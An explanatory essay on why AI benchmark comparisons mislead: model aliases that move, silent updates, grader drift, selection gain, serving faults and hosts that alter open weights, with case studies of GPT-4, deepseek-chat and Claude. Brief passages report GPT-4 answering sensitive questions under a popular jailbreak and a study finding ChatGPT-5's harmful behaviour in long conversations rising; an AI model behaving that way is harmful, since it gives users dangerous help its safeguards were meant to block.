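# Moving Baselines and Late Entries in AI Comparisons

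## What an AI comparison rests on, and how its parts can shift

People compare AI systems mainly by giving them the same test and subtracting the scores. The test, or *benchmark*, is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and the public usually sees the result as a line such as "model B beats model A by 6 points". A *baseline* is the model, human group or earlier score that a new result is judged against, which in this example is model A. The difference in scores is only meaningful if the baseline and the test stay the same, and often they don't. Companies replace the model behind a product name, test makers correct their questions, and markers change their standards. A model that enters the comparison late may also have had the test's questions in its training data. A *moving baseline* is one that changes between two measurements that people then compare as if it had stayed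 the same.

### What stands behind six points

That line rests on two systems, a set of test items (questions or tasks), a harness, a grader and two dates. The *harness* is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and budget during the test. The *grader* scores the model's output and can be a program that runs checks, another model with marking instructions, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) means evaluating the harness and the model together.

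The harness affects scores more than most readers of a chart would guess. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs many of these tests itself. Its post *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by up to 11%, and the score of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The test items can also differ. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it evaluated o3, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

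Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment even closer to the six-point example. Engineers gave one Claude model the same harness and the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and varied only the computing resources available. The most generous setup beat the strictest by 6 points. The engineers advise distrusting leads under 3 points until both sides have documented and matched their setups. If A took the test in January and B in October, any of these parts may have changed in between, and a bar chart would not show the change.

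### Names, versions and what a user reaches

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who tests a model through a website or a programming interface is testing a *served system*, which consists of the weights plus the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, routing, numerical precision and compute settings. The same weights form two different served systems if a school app runs them behind a strict filter and a laboratory runs them without one. An outsider who sees only the output cannot tell how much of it is due to the model itself. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem.

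A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, such as gpt-4o. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that calls language models, classifies relying on an alias alone as a defect, because the program's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new snapshots behind the alias chat-latest on June 24 and August 6, and Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every release.

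A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but Anthropic adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text) can still change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

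Researchers who ignore the distinction between aliases and snapshots can permanently lose track of which model they tested. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of how language models handle genetic resistance to drugs, accessed its hosted models through undated aliases and states that it cannot recover which snapshots it tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked nine providers and found that only two publish a central list of the snapshot behind each alias.

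A *silent update* is a change of any size to a served system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose against a named version and date. For example, a company makes a silent update if it loosens its safety filter, keeps the model's name and publishes nothing. OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-5.4 read images in March 2026 and kept the name, but the update was not silent because OpenAI logged the fix with a date. Image scores from before and after the repair may still differ.

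In a *version swap*, someone reports a score from one version of a model under the name of another. A company might tune an experimental build for a leaderboard, then publish that build's rank beside the name of the model it sells.

A *late entry* is a model or forecast submitted after others, when more information about the test or its answers is available. For example, a 2026 model that takes a 2024 test is a late entry. Its *information advantage* is the part of its score that comes from the extra information rather than from greater ability. If worked solutions to the test were online before the model was trained, and they help it get three more questions in a hundred right, its information advantage is 3 percentage points.

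### The parts of a published gap

One line of arithmetic holds most of this together:

**published gap = true gap + drift + information advantage + selection gain + noise**

The true gap is the difference the two snapshots would show on the same items, with the same harness and grader, if neither had advance knowledge of the test. Drift is the effect of changes to the test, harness or grader between the two dates. Selection gain is the increase in score a developer gets by trying several times and reporting the best result, and noise is variation due to chance.

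In an invented example, Model A scores 60 out of 100 on a test in January. Model B takes the same test in October, when the grader has become 2 points more lenient and familiarity with the test's format adds 3 points. Neither score is the best of several tries, and luck doesn't affect either one.

| | Model A, January | Model B, October |
|---|---|---|
| Score under January's grader, with no familiarity | 60 | 66 |
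| More lenient grader | 0 | +2 |
| Familiarity with the format | 0 | +3 |
| Published score | 60 | 71 |

The published gap is 11 points, but the true gap is 6. Adding up the effects of the parts slightly oversimplifies, because the parts can interact. A lenient grader may raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's, and scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

Human graders can also become harsher over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or vote that both are bad. They used about 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5%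 to 23.3%, although the models had not changed. The same voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat through 2024, so side-by-side verdicts remained comparable across dates even though absolute verdicts did not.

The obvious fix is a *re-run*, which means testing the old model again with the current test, harness and grader. In the invented example, A would now score 62, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 9. The grader's 2 points cancel because both models receive them. The 3 points for familiarity remain because a frozen snapshot cannot learn a format that became common after its training. Chen and colleagues applied a related method to the Arena votes. They used other frozen models to estimate each month's shift and subtracted it,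 which cut the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

A re-run through an alias that has moved tests a different model. Suppose the name "A" now leads to a successor that scores 4 points higher than the original. The evaluator requests A and records the successor's score of 66. B's lead drops to 5 points, less than the true 6, even though B's score still contains the 3 points for familiarity. The evaluator may also attribute A's apparent rise from 60 to 66 entirely to grader drift, which accounts for only 2 of those 6 points.

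This can happen even with names that look safe. Google's documentation gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a "stable" version, but according to Google (2026), requests for it have gone automatically to gemini-3.6-flash since October 8, 2026. Google announced the change, so an attentive evaluator can avoid the mistake, but an old test script will run without an error and record the newer model's answers under the older name.

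### Random noise and systematic shift

Noise is the part of a score that would change if someone repeated the test under the same conditions, with other questions from the same pool or another draw of the model's answers. It is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and statisticians can estimate its size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. A score of *p* on *n* right-or-wrong questions then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets half of 164 questions right, this is about 4 points, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 times this standard error on either side of the gap.

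The invented scores of 60 and 71 differ by 11 points, while the true gap is 6. On a test of 164 questions, the interval around the 11-point gap runs from about 1 to 21, so the true gap is well inside it. On a test of 5,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 9.1 and 12.9, which excludes the true gap and makes the wrong number look certain.

Adding questions reduces noise because lucky and unlucky deviations cancel as they accumulate. It doesn't remove the effects of the grader's leniency and B's familiarity with the format, which raise B's expected score every time, so someone who repeated the comparison next week would get about 11 again. Miller's other techniques have the same limit. For example, if both models answered the same questions, an analyst can work with the difference on each question. When the two models' question scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.5, this halves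 the variance of the gap, which narrows the interval without moving its centre.

Judging more items reduces the error from the choice of items, but the error from the choice of judge falls only when more judges are added. Messing (2026) shows this on real data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using language models to judge 4,676 Arena match-ups. Messing took the right value to be the average over three judges and five wordings of the prompt, then built ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. At 2,000 matches, the intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time instead of the intended 95%, a lower rate than at 100 matches. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tries to estimate ability from transcripts of tests that models have nearly solved, reports at least two settings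 in which predictions got worse as more items were judged and never recovered.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If they have all become more lenient, just as Arena's voters all became harsher, their average shifts too.

Selection gain comes from noise, but it is systematic because the developer always keeps the top result. Messing gives its expected size as E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)] × σ, where *k* is the number of tries, each *Z* is a random draw from a standard bell curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 2 points, the best of ten equally good tries scores about 3 points too high on average. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on the Arena before launch. For that many tries and a typical number of votes, Messing projects a gain of 10 points on the Arena's rating scale with human voters, and 41 if a single language model with a single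 prompt judged instead. More votes reduce the chance variation from who voted on what, but they don't remove a judge's own biases.

### Old scores in a trend

Readers tend to check the newest score and take the older ones as settled, but an error in an older score also distorts the trend line. The slope of a line through two scores is the difference in score divided by the difference in time, so a first score that is 3 points too low steepens the line exactly as much as a last score that is 3 points too high.

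With more points, an error's effect on the slope depends on how far its date is from the middle of the period. When an ordinary least-squares line is fitted to five yearly scores, an error of *e* points in the score from year *t* changes the slope by *e* × (*t* − *t̄*)/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t̄* is the middle year and the sum over all five years is 10. The slope increases by one point a year if the first score is 5 points too low or the last score is 5 points too high. An error in the middle year does not change the slope.

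The same holds for a *doubling time*, the time in which a measured capability doubles along a fitted trend. Four doublings in 24 months give a doubling time of 6 months. If the first measurement was half the true value, only three doublings took place, and the doubling time was 8 months.

Errors in old scores are also harder to fix. Researchers can retest a current model if its score is doubtful, but providers retire their old models. Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 in one well-known 2023 comparison are no longer available, so nobody can run them again.

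## GPT-4 and deepseek-chat as names for changing models

Complaints about GPT-4 prompted the 2023 comparison whose GPT-3.5 versions are now gone. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a few months many regular users believed it had got worse. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that "The API does not just change without us telling you" and that the models there were static. (An API is the interface through which other software calls a model.) Willison (2023) pointed out on a software blog that this covered the API but not ChatGPT, which Willison suspected OpenAI updated much more often.

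OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 13, 2023) introduced two snapshots, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and gave developers two weeks' notice that the plain names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo would switch to them. The post calls the plain names "stable model names", although they were aliases and only the dated names stayed fixed. Developers who wanted to keep the March model of GPT-4 had to request gpt-4-0314.

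In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of both models on the same questions. Although the title refers to ChatGPT, the tests used the API, with versions that OpenAI had named and dated, so they can't show whether the chat website changed or whether OpenAI changed anything without notice. The results show how much the answers could change for a program that requested gpt-4 without specifying a version, before and after that name switched from the March snapshot to the June one.

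In the test that made the news, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March snapshot was right 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. The first version of the paper also reported that far less of the June snapshot's code ran without changes.

### The reply: all 500 numbers were prime

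Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that the correct answer to every prime-number question was "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero, regardless of its ability to identify primes. So they also tested the models on 500 composite numbers (whole numbers that have divisors besides 1 and themselves). The March GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June GPT-4 classified almost all of them as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. On this evidence, most of the collapse in GPT-4's accuracy came from a change in its default guess.

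The code result had a similar flaw. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its programs, which a chat window uses to display code in a box. The grader ran each reply unedited, and the marks made the programs fail.

Both objections rest on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour, which is what it does under the prompt it is given. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability comes from pre-training, which is expensive, takes months, and isn't repeated for an existing model. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs much less, and happens regularly. They therefore expect behaviour to drift while capability stays about the same, and they found nothing in the paper that contradicts this. They concede that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose product has just stopped working.

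### How much of the finding survives

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers, several new tasks, and a second code score that ignores the formatting marks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results from the revised version:

| Task | Questions | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", correct | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
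| Opinion survey, answered | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Code that passes as delivered | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code that passes without the extra text | 50 | 52.0% | 70.0% |

The June score on primes reflects guessing. That snapshot labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, and a model that labels every number composite gets 50% on a set of half primes and half composites.

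The March score of 84.0% is harder to interpret. If the March snapshot still classified 97.6% of the primes correctly, it must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found that it got almost none right. Both results can be right because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sampled evenly from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30.

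Of the composites in that range, 67% are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and the rest prime would score about 84% on the revised test, as the March snapshot did. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was doing the same thing, but the examples in the paper fit. The March snapshot correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 as primes, but wrongly wrote that 3 does not divide 4323. So under this prompt the June snapshot had probably lost the ability to reject easy composites, and there is little sign that either snapshot could test the hard ones.

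The happy-number test, which was added to the paper after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, is better evidence for a real loss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval. The June snapshot answered "one" most of the time and was right about a third of the time, so a fixed guess can't explain the March score of 83.6%.

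The difference came from step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told the models to reason before answering. The March snapshot wrote about 2,160 characters per question, while the June snapshot wrote 10. Without that instruction, both did poorly, with the March snapshot scoring 27.0% and the June snapshot 32.0%. The instruction had raised the March snapshot's score by 57 points, but the June snapshot no longer followed it. A different wording might have restored the reasoning, which would mean the capability was still there, but anyone who kept the old prompt lost the benefit.

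Without the extra text, the 42-point fall in the code result becomes an 18-point rise. That rise is uncertain, since with 50 problems its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 37 points if the two runs are treated as independent. Formatting can also produce apparent gains. GPT-4's score on questions that required looking up several facts in Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the harness often couldn't parse the format of the March snapshot's replies. This gain should be discounted for the same reason as the loss in code.

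The changes in willingness to answer are changes in behaviour by anyone's definition, so the critique doesn't undermine them. The researchers checked that the changes weren't just randomness. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey opinions between March and June, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions). The share of sensitive questions it answered with the jailbreak fell from 78% to 31%.

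Scores on more ordinary tests changed less. GPT-4's score on US medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, although 12.2% of its answers changed. ChatLog, which separately recorded ChatGPT's responses over time, found shifts of mostly under 5% on common benchmarks. The large changes came on tasks where a refusal, a formatting habit or missing step-by-step reasoning could decide the score. The study is good evidence that what users get under the same model name can change greatly in three months, but weak evidence that GPT-4 became less able.

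### Ten releases behind deepseek-chat

GPT-4's alias moved once during that episode. The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved the name deepseek-chat much more often. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists every switch, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases in nineteen months:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Example of a change DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Instruction following, 63.9% to 77.6% |
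| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | MATH problems, 55.0% to 71.0% |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Chat and coding models merged |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | MATH-500 problems, 74.8% to 82.8% |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | No scores in the log |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | AIME competition problems, 39.6% to 59.4% |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model with thinking and non-thinking modes |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
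| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No scores in the log |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | No scores in the log |

Some of these models were available as deepseek-chat only briefly, V2.5-1210 for sixteen days and V3.1-Terminus for seven. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name on July 24.

DeepSeek published each of these updates with a version and a date. It has kept changing models in the same way under newer names, including names that look like versions. Developers who asked for deepseek-v4-flash got a preview model from April 2026, a retrained model from July 31, and V4.1 Flash from September 10. DeepSeek changed the model behind the current name, deepseek-flash, again on October 17, and the score it reports on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3 in five weeks.

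The July 31 switch also bears on the argument about GPT-4. DeepSeek says it kept the preview's architecture and size and redid only the post-training, yet it reports agent benchmark results far above those of its V4-Pro preview. Perhaps the new training only drew out abilities that were already there, but that makes no difference to anyone comparing scores. The 2023 expectation that capability stays roughly constant while behaviour drifts now looks unreliable.

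### Two papers that cite only "deepseek-chat"

Suppose Paper A, posted on November 20, 2024, reports that deepseek-chat answered 58% of a set of tax questions correctly. Paper B, posted exactly a year later, tests deepseek-chat on the same questions with a new prompting method and reports 71%. Neither paper names a snapshot or gives the dates of its runs. Because the model's name is the same, Paper B uses 58% as its baseline and credits its method with the 13-point gain.

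If both teams ran their tests within the six months before posting, DeepSeek's log narrows things down only this far:

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported name | deepseek-chat | deepseek-chat |
| Possible models | V2-0517, V2-0628, V2.5 | V3-0324, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp |
| Reported score | 58% | 71% |

The two papers tested different models in all twelve possible pairs. In DeepSeek's log, single releases raised scores on the mathematics tests by between 8 and 20 points, so the new method could have added 13 points, added nothing, or lowered the score. Paper B's results may also come from more than one model, since a run from September 20 to September 30, 2025 would have mixed answers from three.

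A sentence in Paper A giving the test date as October 3, 2024, would have let readers identify the model as V2.5 from DeepSeek's change log. But a date doesn't help if the provider never published the change. The better remedy was for Paper B to re-run Paper A's old prompt alongside the new one, on the same days, alternating between the two. Even a model switch halfway through would then have affected both prompts about equally.

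According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider can repoint. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That is important to know about a product, but the name alone doesn't show whether the change came from a new snapshot or some other part of the served system. The paper also criticizes the drift studies it reviews, including the 2023 one, because none of them states how small a change its measurements could have detected.

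### Alias policies at the end of 2026

Anthropic has moved towards fixed names. In the autumn of 2025, *The next generation of Claude Models* described Anthropic's short model names as aliases that typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended dated names for finished products. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each short name has referred to one fixed snapshot, and Anthropic releases any updated version under a new name. Readers of older papers have to remember which rule applied. Even specialists can confuse the two rules. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and describe the 4.6 generation's names as fixed in another.

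Google uses more kinds of model name, and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" aliases. The alias gemini-flash-latest moved to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. Outsiders may have trouble checking which model an alias points to on a given day. A developer who posted *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI* on Google's forum couldn't find a way to look it up on the company's cloud platform. Google says only that its "stable" models "usually don't change".

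Researchers face a larger risk when Google retires a model, because the old name can then lead to a different model. In March 2026 Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It has since done the same with major releases. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from a different product line, since December 1, 2026. From December 15, requests for gemini-4-argon will go to gemini-4-carbon, nine weeks after Argon's general release.

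By contrast, Google's *Model versions*, as it stood in May 2026, warns that a request for a retired model on the company's cloud platform typically returns an error. OpenAI's 2023 announcement likewise said that requests for the March snapshots would eventually fail. Forwarding requests to another model keeps a business's product running, but an error is much better for a researcher because it stops the experiment before the other model's answers enter the results.

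### What a closed model can still support

How much this damages research depends on what the researchers want to claim. Michaelov and colleagues sort claims about closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a provider's service. Some claims hold even when the version changes. If a model solves a problem and people can check the solution, that solution stays correct after the model is gone. One documented success also proves that some system could do the task. Closed models are also the right subject for studies of how a widely used product affects its users.

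Michaelov and colleagues accept measuring a closed model's general performance, or comparing it with another model's, only in principle. The provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that it was doing both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all of this. Anthropic's fixed names meet the first condition, but each name still has a retirement date. Claims about a model's internal mechanisms require access to the weights, so closed models can't support them. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using models with published weights wherever possible, because researchers can keep a copy and run the same version later.

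This standard is demanding, and the obvious objection is that the strongest models are often closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that people learn little from an unreliable comparison, however impressive the model. That seems right for a claim such as "GPT-4 is better than Claude at tax law", which gives no versions or dates. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that two named snapshots gave certain answers on specific days through specific services. Readers can use that claim, provided they don't extend it to whatever models the names refer to a year later.

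It helps to publish the models' answers, because other people can then score them by a different rule. Chen, Zaharia and Zou released all their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still, for example, strip the formatting marks from the 2023 code and score it again. Asking new questions requires access to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could try their composite numbers in July 2023 because OpenAI was still serving the March snapshots. OpenAI had planned to withdraw them that September, but postponed this to at least June 2024 after developers objected.

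## How faults and hosting change a model whose weights stay the same

A dated snapshot fixes a model's weights, but not the machines and software that run them. Mistakes and cost-saving choices in how the model is run can lower its score by more than the gap between it and its nearest rival.

### Three faults in serving Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made answers worse in late summer 2025, and attributes them to infrastructure alone.

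| Fault | Models | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Most likely token dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25–26 | September 4–12 |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers made that share much larger, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

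The risk of misrouting depended heavily on which service a tester used. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If two testers had requested the same snapshot on the same day, one from Anthropic and one through Google, only the first would have had much chance of encountering the fault.

The second fault was a wrong configuration on the TPU servers. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code.

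The third fault was in how tokens were drawn. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPUs work natively in 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) converted only some steps. The steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Engineers had worked around a related symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

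Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults. The company says that the evaluations weren't sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a model gets 70% on a 500-question test, where the standard error is about 2 points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of those fail, the score falls by only about 0.6 points. If 16% are misrouted, but misrouting spoils only one in ten of the answers that would have been right, the score falls by about 1.1 points, which is still less than the standard error.

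Users' reports didn't settle the matter either, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) and thought the company was simply relying more on evaluations.

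According to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Until then, anyone who published a Sonnet 4 score from August had no way of knowing that a fault might have affected it. The repair also changed the served system, because Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. The company advised that some users might want to readjust a sampling setting.

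### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 users complained again, mainly about Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that some of the heaviest users thought performance had declined, and that the company denied that a shortage of computing power was the cause. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes in the product and said the API was unaffected.

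The first was a change to a setting on March 4, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In the company's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and most users kept the new default. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints.

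Anthropic then introduced a bug on March 26. It meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most of the company's own sessions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

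On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The company had tested the line for several weeks and found no harm. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The weights contributed only indirectly, because Opus 4.7 was wordy and the limit was one of several attempts to curb that.

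A benchmark that called the API during these weeks would have been accurate for the API but misleading about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a user's objection that system prompts change after benchmarks are published. After the reversal, Claude Code defaulted to "xhigh" effort for Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model, so comparisons of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 at default settings also compared different amounts of thinking.

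Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial about computing power. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company called compute a constraint across the industry but maintained that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. In its own account, it also said that medium effort helped users get more out of their usage limits. Saving compute was therefore at least a side benefit of the first change, though Anthropic's stated reason was to reduce waiting time.

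### Testing whether a host serves the published weights

Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but large models need expensive hardware, so most people rent them from one of the hosting companies that offer them, often a dozen or more. Hosts can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and few disclose the precision they use. They also choose their own serving software and length limits.

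*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a host serves the same model as the published weights. The null hypothesis is that, on the chosen prompts, every possible reply is as probable from the host as from the published weights. The tester collects replies from both, typically ten for each of 20 to 25 prompts, and measures how alike they are by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match.

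The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

**similarity within *P* + similarity within *Q* − 2 × similarity between *P* and *Q***

If host and reference are the same, all three averages are about equal and the statistic is near zero. In an invented example, pairs of reference replies match at 24% of positions, pairs of host replies at 28%, and mixed pairs at 18%, so the statistic is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.16. To see whether chance could produce that value, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the reference alone and records how often their statistic is at least 0.16.

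In simulations with known alterations, such as quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text), the test detected the altered model a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints (each one model at one host) in summer 2024, covering four of Meta's Llama models and nine hosts. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four failed, while every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

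Eleven is probably an undercount, because an endpoint failed only if it differed from the weights at both of two common precisions, and because the audit compared characters instead of tokens, which makes small alterations harder to detect. However, an endpoint that differs from the weights isn't necessarily less accurate. On a set of coding problems, the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, but the main difference in the sample replies is that it repeats itself more, which a change in sampling settings could also cause.

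*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers that offer unofficial access to well-known models. At one reseller, the replies sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a seller, because the result covers only the prompts tested.

### Scores for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 by host

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and within days the testing company Artificial Analysis had compared the model's hosts on that year's AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the results. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs. Groq had 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7%.

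Azure scored lower because its servers ran an old version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. Five days after Willison's post, Azure and Groq both scored 93.3%. Anyone who measured the model through Azure in the first week would have scored it 13 points too low, even though the model's name and weights were correct.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a regular index of such losses. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the company runs the published weights on its own machines, at the highest recommended precision, and gives each host's score as a percentage of its own result. Tests of tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents count equally. The table shows eight of the hosts. The November scores come from the company's *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking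 & Analysis* page and the October scores from the Chinese edition, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API 服务商基准测试与分析*.

| Host | October 2026, index v1.0 | November 2026, index v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Together AI | 77% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |

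More than a year after release, the gap between the best and worst hosts was still 26 points. Hosts' rankings can also change. Amazon ranked near the bottom in August 2025 and at the top in November 2026, while Together AI moved in the opposite direction, though the two rankings came from different tests.

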